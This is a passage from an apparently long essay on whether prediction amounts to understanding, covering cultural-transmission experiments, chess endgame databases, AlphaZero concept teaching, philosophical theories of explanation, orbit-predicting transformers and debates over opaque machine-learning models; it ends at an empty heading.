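Ryle's wit and the chick sexers each acquired their own skill, but much of what people use took many people to develop. A procedure can improve as it passes from person to person even if none of them understands it. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* describes a 2019 experiment on this by Derex and colleagues.

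French university students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. Two things determine how fast it goes. Weights near the axle make the wheel easier to spin, and an off-centre balance can give it a better start. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and the next student in the chain saw the settings and results of the last two. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would reach the bottom first.

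The first students' final wheels averaged 124 metres an hour and the fifth students' averaged 146, out of a possible 154 or so. Scores on the prediction test barely changed, from 4.6 out of 10 for the first students to 4.5 for the fifth. The fifth students had inherited much better wheels but understood how they worked no better than the first students, who had started from nothing.

In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a theory of how the wheel worked for the next student to read. Their wheels improved at about the same rate as those in the chains without theories. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about how close the weights were to the axle, 17 received one about balance, and only 6 received one covering both. The other 18 theories were irrelevant. Students whose inherited theory covered only one factor did better on test questions about that factor and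 worse on questions about the other. Those who had read that the weights should be close to the axle mostly built balanced wheels, so they rarely saw how unbalanced ones performed.

Olivier Morin, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History who took no part in the study, told Scientific American that an imperfect causal understanding is not the same as none. The students did not try settings at random and tended to avoid arrangements that would obviously slow the wheel. He seems right, and this limits what the experiment shows. Some understanding probably helped each student choose what to try, but the improvement over five generations did not depend on anyone's understanding getting better. Ordinary engineering can work like this too. TCAS, for example, kept working after people had forgotten why some of its rules were there.

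### A complete answer book for a chess endgame

A person who has tacit knowledge can at least perform the skill. A pilot who follows advice from ACAS X does not have even tacit knowledge of how to choose that advice, and she could not produce it herself if the display failed. To acquire the skill, she would have to absorb what is in the system's table, and some of the best evidence on whether people can do this comes from chess.

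An endgame database gives the best move in every possible position with a particular small set of pieces. The computer builds it by working backwards from the final positions, much as dynamic programming fills the ACAS X table, except that chess involves no chance. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson built a database for two bishops against a knight. According to long-standing chess theory, the side with the knight could draw by reaching a defensive position described by the nineteenth-century analysts Kling and Horwitz. The database proved that the bishops generally win, although this can take more than 60 moves, and the rules allow a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move.

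John Roycroft, a British authority on endgames, then tried to master this one with the database's help, an attempt he described in *Expert against Oracle* (1988). He could look up the best move in any position and see how the win continued. Yet despite long study he did not achieve reliable mastery, and he lacked a manageable set of ideas for deciding what to do in the next position.

Roycroft was one person studying one unusually hard endgame, so his failure does not prove that humans can learn nothing from the database. The grandmaster John Nunn later used such databases to write *Secrets of Pawnless Endings* (1994), which explains in words much of what they contain. But Nunn, an exceptional player, had to work hard to find those explanations, and they do not replace the databases.

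Donald Michie had been worrying about Roycroft's difficulty for years. Michie had been a codebreaker with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park and then a geneticist, and the British Library's *Biology in machine intelligence* credits him with establishing AI research in Britain almost single-handedly. He thought people can use a procedure only if it fits what he called the human window, which means it requires neither too much memory nor too much calculation. An endgame database is far too big to remember. A program that searches millions of positions before each move needs little memory but far more calculation than a person can do.

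Michie (1982) described patterns in the rook-against-knight endgame that chess masters recognise easily but that are "effectively impossible to program". He did not think the answer was to make experts write everything down. The program ID3 could instead produce decision trees for such patterns from examples. Such a tree can classify every position correctly but still group the positions in ways that mean nothing to a chess master. One remedy was structured induction, in which an expert first divides the problem into named parts and the computer then learns a small tree for each. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) continued along these lines.

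Michie's concern extended beyond chess to settings such as air traffic control and nuclear power, which he and Danny Kopec discussed in *Mismatch between Machine Representations and Human Concepts* (1983), a report for the European Community. An operator who cannot follow what a machine is doing is in a poor position to notice that it has gone wrong, or to take over when it has. Roycroft's experience makes this worry more serious, because he was an expert with plenty of time and still could not reliably take over from the database.

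In 1988 Michie proposed three standards for machine learning. The weakest requires only that a program perform better after seeing data. The next also requires it to express what it has learned in explicit symbols. The strongest, which he called ultra-strong, requires that people can use what the program expresses to perform better themselves. A decision tree that nobody can follow meets the second standard but not the third.

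### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far stronger at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and it uses these outputs to search through possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be recovered from the numbers inside the network. That leaves open whether the network also contains useful ideas that people don't have, and whether people could learn them.

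To find out, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in the network and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that its search had considered. They then looked for a list of weights $v$ for which

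$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at each step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ stands for the network's internal numbers along the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ for those along a worse one. In other words, something that $v$ measures is at least as high throughout the better plan. For plans that avoid something, the inequality goes the other way. The method favours lists with few non-zero weights, so that each concept stays fairly simple.

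The researchers next tested whether another program could learn the candidate concepts. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the teacher's move less than 20 per cent of the time in positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and then faced others it had not seen. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The researchers then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because patterns in human games could account for them about as well as patterns in AlphaZero's games.

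*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, names the grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first tried to find the best move in four positions per concept, then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. The researchers had no names for the concepts and did not tell the grandmasters what they were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

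| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from 13 correct answers to 24, and nearly half of the gain came from one player. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten concepts whose scores changed would show a rise about 5 per cent of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises and two falls that add up to 11 extra puzzles imply one of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported standard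 error implies.

The cause of the gain is also unclear. The second set of puzzles may have been easier by chance, or a few hours with AlphaZero's moves may have encouraged the players to consider stranger moves in general. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities, but think players this good are less likely to be influenced in the second way. To help settle the question, a control group of comparable players could study AlphaZero's play in positions unrelated to the concepts and then try the same final puzzles. If they improved just as much, the concepts would not explain the gain. The researchers made this comparison for the computer student, which learned much less from random positions, but not for the grandmasters. Half of the players could also have taken the two sets of puzzles in the opposite order, to check for differences in difficulty.

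Matching AlphaZero's move is an imperfect measure of learning. In the final puzzles, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which counted as wrong. A player could also find the correct move without fully grasping the concept. In one first-round position, AlphaZero's plan was to gain space before winning back a lost pawn. One player found the right pawn move but missed some finer points of the plan, then in the final round rejected AlphaZero's move in a position that called for the same idea.

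People can put some of what AlphaZero found into words. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. Although the detour seems to waste time, the pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved. This explains why AlphaZero's bishop move is good, because it identifies what the result depends on and what would have happened otherwise.

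The researchers wrote that explanation for one position, and they say it may not be clear what their two main examples of the concept have in common. A player who got better at such positions might have acquired an idea they could explain, or only a feel for when AlphaZero would do something odd, and either would produce the same score. The sugar-factory managers and the wheel builders succeeded without being able to answer questions about what they were controlling, so a higher score is only weak evidence of understanding. A better test would be to give the grandmaster the same position with Black's pawn back on its original square and ask whether the queen sacrifice still works.

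## Does successful prediction amount to understanding?

A grandmaster who finds AlphaZero's move has in effect predicted what AlphaZero would play, but whether she understands why the move is good seems to be a further question. The most influential theory of explanation in the mid-twentieth century linked prediction and understanding much more closely. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and a description of the particular circumstances. An astronomer explains last year's eclipse by deducing it from the laws of motion and the earlier positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon. If she had made the same deduction two years ago, she would have predicted it. On this view, an explanation and a prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether anyone already knows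 of the event.

### Hempel's symmetry thesis and its counterexamples

In philosophy, the symmetry thesis implies that every good explanation could have served as a prediction, and that every good prediction could serve as an explanation.

The barometer is the standard counterexample to the claim that predictions explain. Suppose it is a law that a storm follows whenever the barometer reading drops sharply. Anyone can then deduce from that law and today's sharp drop that a storm is coming. But the drop doesn't explain the storm, because falling air pressure causes both, and holding the needle in place would not prevent the storm.

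The flagpole, a case usually credited to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, is harder to dismiss because its law has no exceptions. A pole of height $h$, with the sun at an angle $\theta$ above the horizon, casts a shadow of length

$$s = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}$$

With the sun at 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. The pole's height explains the shadow's length, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall, even though we can deduce either length from the other. Both deductions are valid and use the same law, so something other than logical form must make one of them an explanation.

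Hempel came to doubt that every adequate prediction is also a potential explanation. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), he considered the small white spots that appear inside the cheeks a few days before a measles rash. They predict the rash but don't seem to explain it. He suggested that we may be reluctant to call them an explanation because we doubt that the rash always follows, since a little of the virus injected into the cheek might produce the spots alone. That reply doesn't help with the flagpole, whose height can be reliably calculated from the length of its shadow but isn't explained by it.

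Hempel continued to defend the claim that every good explanation could have served as a prediction. Michael Scriven had challenged it with the example of paresis, a form of brain damage that only people with untreated syphilis develop. Syphilis seems to explain a patient's paresis, but most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so nobody could have predicted it. Hempel answered that syphilis alone is therefore not an adequate explanation.

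A collision advisory is like a falling barometer, which predicts a storm without causing it. A pilot who hears "Climb, climb" can infer from the system's track record that climbing will probably keep the aircraft apart. But the positions and speeds of the two aircraft explain both why the system gives that advice and why climbing is safe. If a fault made the loudspeaker say "Climb" at random, climbing would be no safer.

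### Does understanding require an explanation?

Most later accounts agree that the barometer reader lacks something but disagree about what. To compare these accounts, suppose we ask two people why climbing was right in the encounter with the level aircraft overhead. The pilot obeyed the advice and knows that the system is reliable, but has no other idea why it was right. The engineer built the table and knows the penalties and the airspace model it is based on. She has also studied charts of a simplified version, and suspects that too little time remained to descend and pass underneath. She can test this by adding ten seconds to the encounter and checking in the table whether the advice changes to "descend".

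Michael Strevens, in *No Understanding without Explanation* (2013), holds that a person understands why something happened only if they grasp a correct explanation of it, one that picks out the causes that made a difference and omits the rest. This accounts for the barometer case and separates understanding from the feeling of understanding. An eighteenth-century chemist who thought that burning wood released a substance called phlogiston could readily answer questions about fires, but he did not understand why wood burns. Strevens would say he was good at understanding *with* his theory, meaning that he could use it to construct explanations, though the explanations were wrong.

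The pilot clearly fails this test. The engineer passes if lack of time really made the difference. A critic can object that the test depends heavily on the word "grasp", which Strevens leaves largely unanalysed. For example, the engineer might be able to state the right explanation without seeing how time, speed and the pilot's delay combine to make it true.

Kareem Khalifa treats understanding as a matter of degree in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017). Someone has minimal understanding of why an event happened if she believes some explanation of it that is approximately true. She understands better as she grasps more of the correct explanations and the connections between them, and as her grasp comes closer to scientific knowledge, which requires comparing her explanation with plausible rivals. Khalifa argues that understanding takes no special mental ability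 beyond what is needed to know explanations.

By this standard, a pilot who thought "we couldn't have got below him in time" would understand a little, even if she was guessing. The engineer would understand more if she checked her idea against the table. But the minimal level is so low that a passenger would also reach it by repeating the engineer's sentence and believing it.

Alison Hills's account in *Understanding Why* (2016) implies that the passenger lacks understanding. Hills thinks we can know why something is so by being told, but that understanding why also requires several abilities. The person must be able to follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She must also be able to draw the conclusion from the reasons and supply the reasons when given the conclusion, both in the original case and in similar ones.

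Suppose an instructor tells the pilot after landing that there was no time to pass underneath. She now knows why climbing was right, but she doesn't yet understand why if she can't say whether the same advice would have been right with 40 seconds left, or with the other aircraft descending. The engineer can explain this case in her own words, but she often has to look up what the table will advise in the next one, so her understanding is patchy.

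Paulina Sliwa, in *Understanding and Knowing* (2015), argues that such abilities are a product of knowledge, so a pilot stuck on the 40-second case just needs to know more. This seems partly right, although it is hard to say what finite list of further facts would be enough. Hills's account also has difficulty with the chick sexers and others who handle new cases well but can't say how, because it requires them to be able to explain.

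Peter Lipton allowed that people can understand something without being able to explain it. In *Understanding without Explanation* (2009), he identifies understanding with the benefits explanations bring, such as knowledge of causes or a sense of why something had to happen, and asks whether people can get these benefits without an explanation. For example, Mars sometimes appears to reverse direction against the stars. Lipton said he had not properly understood this until he saw it demonstrated in a planetarium, where a viewer can watch the faster Earth overtake Mars on the inside. Another viewer might see exactly what produces the effect but be unable to put it into words.

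Lipton's other examples include Galileo's argument about falling bodies. If heavy stones fell faster than light ones, a light stone tied to a heavy one should slow it down. Yet the two together weigh more than the heavy stone alone, so they should also fall faster than it does. The contradiction shows that heavy stones cannot fall faster than light ones because of their weight, but it doesn't identify any cause of the stones' fall. Buijsman and Durán mention another possible example from Victor Gijsbers, who claims that a good biological classification can improve our understanding of species without explaining anything.

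Khalifa replies that anyone who also had the explanation would understand more, so explanations remain the standard for judging other forms of understanding. Strevens's supporters could add that the planetarium visitor does grasp an explanation, though not one in words. If so, much of the disagreement is about what to call an explanation. On Lipton's view, a pilot could come to understand encounters by flying hundreds of varied ones in a simulator until she had a feel for how they unfold, which she would not get from obeying spoken instructions.

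### Does the theory have to be true?

Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks argue that understanding a phenomenon requires an explanation from an intelligible theory. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can reason with it as well as calculate. Ludwig Boltzmann, for example, pictured a gas as molecules flying about in a box. Heat makes them move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure must rise. A physicist who could only feed numbers into the equations for a gas would lack the skill to reason this way.

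Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding* describes their test of intelligibility as whether scientists can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations". The review notes that this is only a sufficient condition, so a theory that fails might be intelligible in some other way. Whether a theory passes depends on the scientists and their period. Christiaan Huygens could not accept that bodies attract each other across empty space, but later physicists learned to reason comfortably with the idea.

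The engineer can treat the model behind her table as a theory of this sort, but the pilot has no theory to which the test could apply. Without calculating, the engineer can see that late alerts would be pointless if pilots responded more slowly, and that a higher penalty for reversing advice should lead to fewer reversals. She can foresee these general tendencies but seldom the advice in a particular encounter, which is why ACAS X took nine rounds of adjustment.

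De Regt (2015) argues in *Scientific understanding* that the crucial condition for understanding is intelligibility, not truth. One objection is that a false theory could be very easy to use. De Regt also requires a theory to be consistent and to fit the observations, which rules out astrology. Ptolemy's astronomy is a harder case, because it put the Earth at the centre but fitted the observations of its day quite well and was usable by people with the right training. De Regt can accept that Ptolemy's followers understood the planets by the standards of their time, but many philosophers would say they only thought they did.

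Catherine Elgin gives a better reason for tolerating falsehood. In *Understanding and the Facts* (2007), she points out that Copernicus's theory improved on Ptolemy's even though it wrongly gave the Earth a circular orbit. *True Enough* (2017) extends the point to idealised models. Real gas molecules have size and attract each other, but a model that treats them as dimensionless points with no attraction reveals how gases behave at low pressure. Elgin calls such assumptions felicitous falsehoods. They contribute to understanding when the account as a whole is still constrained by the facts and the departures from truth don't matter for the purpose.

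Strevens would say that the gas model helps us understand a truth, that attraction between molecules makes almost no difference at low pressure, and that the falsehood is just a convenient way to express it. Whichever of them is right, Elgin's question is worth asking about the engineer's charts, because one idealised model can be true enough for one of its lessons and misleading about another. The reason "too little time to pass underneath" probably still holds for real pilots, because they also need time to respond. The advice to stay silent in the last few seconds may not hold, because it rests on the model pilot's fixed five-second delay.

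In *Beyond Explanation* (2020), Finnur Dellsén argues that understanding does not require an explanation. On his account, someone understands a phenomenon to the extent that she grasps an accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on and what it does not. We can therefore understand things that have no explanation. For example, someone who knows that nothing determines when a particular radioactive atom decays understands that event better than someone who is still looking for the trigger.

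Opaque procedures raise a problem for Dellsén's use of the word "grasp". The ACAS X table accurately and comprehensively records how the advice depends on the situation, and anyone with a copy can look up any entry. If looking up entries counted as grasping, a pilot would understand the procedure perfectly just by having a copy of the table. Otherwise, Dellsén needs something like de Regt's test or Hills's abilities to explain why it doesn't count.

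The table lists the verdicts on why climbing was right in this one encounter. The last row introduces the view that only success matters.

| Account | The pilot who obeys | The engineer who built the table |
|---|---|---|
| De Regt and Dieks | No, she has no theory to use | Yes in outline, seldom for a particular encounter |
| Strevens | No | Yes, if lack of time really made the difference |
| Lipton | No, though simulator practice could change that | Yes, even if she couldn't say why |
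| Hills | No, even if someone tells her the reason | Partly, since she often can't extend it to new cases |
| Khalifa | None, or a little if she guesses right | More than the pilot, and more still after checking |
| Elgin | No | Yes, where her simplified charts are true enough |
| Dellsén | Very little | Some, as far as she grasps the dependences |
| Pragmatist | Yes, while the display works | Yes |

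### Are prediction and control enough?

A pragmatist would say that the pilot and her display avoid collisions better than any theorist could, and that nothing further should matter. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* presents a version of this argument before rejecting it. If accurate predictions lead to drugs that reach the brain and electrical stimulation that stops seizures, the public will probably not mind that no scientist understands how. Governments fund science far more generously than art, and the essay argues that they do so for the benefits rather than the scientists' satisfaction.

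Someone could accept that argument about what is worth paying for and still deny that the scientists understand anything. But pragmatists also have an argument about understanding itself. If someone held up a barometer's needle, a person who relied on the barometer would wrongly predict fine weather, but a person who knew about air pressure would not, because she can also predict what happens when people interfere. If understanding why something happens means being able to say what would have happened had things been different, then it is a kind of predictive ability, and someone who could predict the result of every possible change would seem to lack no understanding.

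*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* accepts much of this. Other things being equal, a person understands a phenomenon better if she can predict it more precisely and in a wider range of circumstances, including imaginary ones. The paper adds that science requires her to communicate what she understands, which a person with a purely practical skill may be unable to do. This requirement seems fair for science, which depends on people checking each other's work, but it is less clear that one person's understanding requires communication, and Lipton would deny that it does.

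The pilot does badly on this broader standard too. She can predict that following the advice will work, but not what the advice would have been if the other aircraft had been higher. She could find out by querying the system, but then the predictive ability would belong to the system. So the pragmatist can say that she understands only if success in the encounters she actually meets is enough for understanding.

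The answer then depends largely on whether success in the usual cases is good evidence of success in altered ones. Computer scientists have tested this on learned models, using a subject where the right answer is well known.

### A model that predicts orbits

Johannes Kepler found in the early seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from a law of gravitation that also explains falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that had learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, had also learned a general law like Newton's.

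The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems from Newton's laws and recorded each body's position at intervals of either a week or six months. They sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict the next position in the sequence. Its predictions were very accurate. On solar systems it had not seen, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of guessing that the planet would stay where it was.

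In Newtonian mechanics, the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities make up the system's state, which determines the next position. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should rely on that state when it learns something new. They made 100 small datasets, each pairing points on orbits with a simple function of the state, and fine-tuned the trained model (trained it a little further) on each one separately. Then they compared its answers on other orbits. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

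The team also fine-tuned the model to predict gravitational force itself. For our own solar system they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces, and the model's predictions for the remaining points were poor. For a larger test they trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find the law its answers implied. Newton's law makes the force proportional to

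$$\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between the bodies. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. In three of the five, the force did not depend on distance at all.

As a check, the team gave the true state to a simple method that copies the answers from the most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law all five times, so the labelled examples contained enough information. But this method had a large advantage over the transformer because it received the masses directly. A planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier star, so the transformer could not have worked that mass out from the positions. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labelled points from each test orbit.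 They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both masses can be worked out from the movements, and again got a wrong law.

A similar experiment with the board game Othello suggests how a model can predict well while missing the underlying state. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always proposed legal ones. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but its reconstruction frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. The network had kept enough information about the board to do what it was trained for. Similarly, a model trained to continue orbits only has to keep the information that helps it do so.

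In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the team asked whether models have made the leap from predictions to a world model, not whether they can. Even with that limit, the result shows that near-perfect accuracy on new cases of a familiar kind isn't enough to infer that a model contains anything like Newton's law for anyone to extract. The Transmitter uses the result against the pragmatist, arguing that a model without the law could never send a rocket to the Moon. That goes too far as a general claim about learned models, because later experiments have made the failure look less fundamental.

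### Was the physics missing, or was the test at fault?

Part of the trouble came from the bins, because a network starts with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001 and has to learn this from examples. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and found that it had learned the layout of space only roughly, with points on a circle coming out as four blurry clouds. A model that can't place a planet accurately can hardly work out the planet's distance from the sun, let alone the force on it.

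Liu and colleagues trained their own transformers on plain coordinates, adding random noise so that the models learned to recover from small errors. They varied how many past positions each model could use, then measured how accurately a weighted sum of its internal numbers could reproduce physical quantities, with 1 as a perfect score. In a model limited to the last two positions, the score was about 0.999 for force and roughly 0.9 for the dimensions of the ellipse. In a model that could use 100 positions, it was about 0.998 for the ellipse and 0.9 for force. The same kind of network therefore came closer to Newton's description, which is based on force, or to Kepler's, which is based on ellipses, depending on how much of the past it could use.

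The Kepler-like model predicted better, probably because fitting a curve through many points averages out the noise. Choosing the model with the most accurate predictions would therefore have meant rejecting the one that represented the force most precisely. Liu and colleagues speculate that Newtonian models would do better in situations unlike the training data, but they did not show this.

Their Newtonian result is also less surprising than it sounds. In their simplified setting, the star has a fixed mass and never moves. A model given two successive positions can predict the next one by extending the straight line through them and adding a correction for gravity. That correction is very nearly the force, so any model that predicts well from two positions has to compute something close to it.

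Another reply is that the test itself is flawed. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal, because it alters the network to fit the new task. They instead leave the network unchanged and check whether a fixed weighted sum of its internal numbers gives the physical quantity. In tests on fluids and orbits under unfamiliar conditions, they report correlations above 0.90 with this method, and values as low as about 0.05 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also make a network appear to have knowledge it lacked. In a simulated supernova, it appeared to recover the energy although the original network had not learned to predict the explosion.

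Internò and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment and found that fine-tuning made the network discard quantities that change along the orbit, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass. This fits the strange formulas Vafa and colleagues obtained, three of which contained a mass and no distance. The match is good evidence that the formulas partly describe what fine-tuning did to the model.

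Vafa and colleagues had already given a reason to distrust the alternative. Many quantities may be readable from a network's internal numbers, but reading one off does not show that the network uses it. Internò and colleagues test whether information about the force is present, while Vafa and colleagues test whether the model uses it on a new problem. The second test seems closer to what Hills or de Regt meant by understanding, since a student who has the inverse-square law in her notes but never thinks of using it does not understand gravity very well.

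Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tried to build more physics into such models and measured the effect on their forecasts. They trained one version to report angular momentum as well as predict positions. Angular momentum stays constant along an orbit because a planet speeds up as it approaches its star. Over three training runs, this version's average position error was 0.14 square astronomical units, compared with 1.08 for the ordinary model (an astronomical unit is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun). The size of the gain is uncertain because the ordinary model's error varied enormously from run to run.

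More accurate models were not always more physically consistent. Adding a component that calculates the distances and relative motions between bodies cut a model's position error from 0.20 to 0.06, the lowest in the main comparison. But the model's predicted orbits kept angular momentum less constant than they did without it. The most accurate model in that comparison therefore violated a basic law of motion more than some of the less accurate ones did.

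Christou and colleagues also repeated the force test, looking at direction, which doesn't depend on the planet's mass. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true direction, the ordinary model averaged 0.34 after fine-tuning. A version with extra training on how a body's representation changes from one moment to the next averaged 0.54, the best of nine models. Its error on ordinary forecasts was more than twice that of the most accurate model, yet it did best on very elongated orbits and on much longer forecasts. Someone who values understanding because it applies to a wider range of cases would hope for this result, but the force scores come from a single training run of each model, and the elongated orbits were within the range it had trained on.

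## Can a model nobody can read still help us understand the world?

The orbit experiments looked for physics inside a network, but scientists often learn from models without examining their inner workings. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that they can do the same with neural networks. She holds that a model's opacity rarely prevents understanding, and that the usual obstacle is what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence that what the model relies on matches what drives the phenomenon.

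### Schelling's checkerboard

Her argument starts with a model that is easy to follow. The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether individual preferences could segregate neighbourhoods by race without institutional racism. He put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard to represent people of two races, and left some squares empty. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stays if three are like it and moves if only two are. After enough moves the board is segregated, although no coin needs a majority of like neighbours to stay where it is.

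Schelling's model gives a how-possibly explanation, which describes causes that could produce a phenomenon without showing that they did. According to Sullivan, the model gave no understanding of why real cities are segregated until researchers found limited evidence, many years later, that such preferences affect where people move. If they had found that institutional racism accounted for all the segregation, the model, though unchanged, would not explain segregation in any real city.

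Someone can learn all this without knowing which coins moved or whether Schelling used a computer. Similarly, a climate model may need to calculate factorials, such as 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040. A program can calculate them in at least two ways, and a climate scientist doesn't need to know which one it uses.

But she does need to know something about how the model works. If all we knew about Schelling's model was that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out, we would learn nothing about preferences. Sullivan thinks scientists already know enough about neural networks to avoid this problem. They choose the structure, know how training adjusts the weights, and test the result on new cases. For networks that classify images, they can also make saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the output.

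### Three networks with the same opacity

Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally hard to read. The first is Deep Patient, which researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained on the medical records of more than 700,000 people. They tested its predictions for 78 conditions on 76,214 patients, and it was particularly good at predicting schizophrenia, which doctors find difficult to predict. Joel Dudley, who helped build it, said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work".

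Sullivan thinks Deep Patient explains how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from medical records, but not why a particular patient develops it. The network also did badly at predicting diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. Its makers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests in a patient's record is weak evidence of her risk. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. A doctor who orders an unusual test often already suspects something, so a network could predict the diagnosis from the order without learning anything about the disease.

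The second network identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs of moles. Link uncertainty is much lower for this network because extensive research already connects a mole's appearance with cancer, and doctors use it to decide which moles to biopsy. Sullivan thinks the network can therefore help doctors understand why a mole needs attention and explain this to patients, though only for white skin, which made up most of its training images.

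Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski built the third network, which guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs each of a gay and a straight person, it correctly identified which was which for 91 per cent of pairs of men and 83 per cent of pairs of women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But many of the cues came from grooming or from how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan adds that much of the existing evidence goes against the theory.

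She concludes that link uncertainty, not opacity, explains why we understand more from some of these networks than from others. Her comparison is good evidence that the link matters. But because the networks are equally opaque, it can't rule out that we would understand more from all of them if they were less opaque.

### Räz and Beisbart's objection

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart make the same logical point as part of a longer objection. They accept that a model needs a link to the phenomenon, but deny that we understand neural networks well enough to use them to explain phenomena.

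They first question the comparison with factorials. Someone who doesn't know how a program calculates factorials still knows what it is calculating and can check any answer. Nobody knows in this way what a network calculates. Take a network that reads handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white. There are

$$2^{28 \times 28} \approx 10^{236}$$

possible images, and the standard collection provides correct answers for 70,000. No short rule gives the right answer for the rest, or predicts what the network will answer. Schelling's rule, by contrast, fits in one sentence, so a social scientist can work out roughly what would happen if people were less tolerant.

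Räz and Beisbart also doubt that Deep Patient gives a how-possibly explanation of disease. It shows how someone could predict schizophrenia but doesn't suggest a possible cause, whereas Schelling's board suggests a possible cause of segregation. This seems right, and it means that the network offers less than Schelling's model did even before anyone tested that model.

Räz and Beisbart also argue that unless we can explain why networks succeed on new cases, we can't rule out that a network relies on features that will fail elsewhere. In one experiment, researchers shuffled the labels on a set of training images, which left no general pattern to learn. The networks learned the shuffled labels anyway, which they could only do by memorising them. Networks that can memorise everything still find general patterns when the labels are correct, and theorists can only partly explain why. Räz and Beisbart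 hope for theorems that limit how badly a network can do on new cases.

Such theorems would probably be less helpful than they seem, because they rest on assumptions about the data. If doctors' suspicions predict the diagnosis in every hospital, a network that relies on those suspicions will do well on new patients, but we will learn nothing about the disease from it.

Räz and Beisbart are more convincing when they argue that we cannot assess the link without knowing about the model. Suppose the melanoma network relied partly on the lighting in specialist clinics, where patients are more likely to have cancer. Research on the colour and outline of moles would then be evidence about something the network wasn't using. Sullivan could reply that this is just link uncertainty, and that researchers could discover the reliance on lighting without looking inside the network, by photographing the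 same moles in different lighting. But that test would also teach them how the network works. A saliency map would help less, since it applies to one image at a time and shows only how the output responds to small changes in that image.

### Tamir and Shech's criticism

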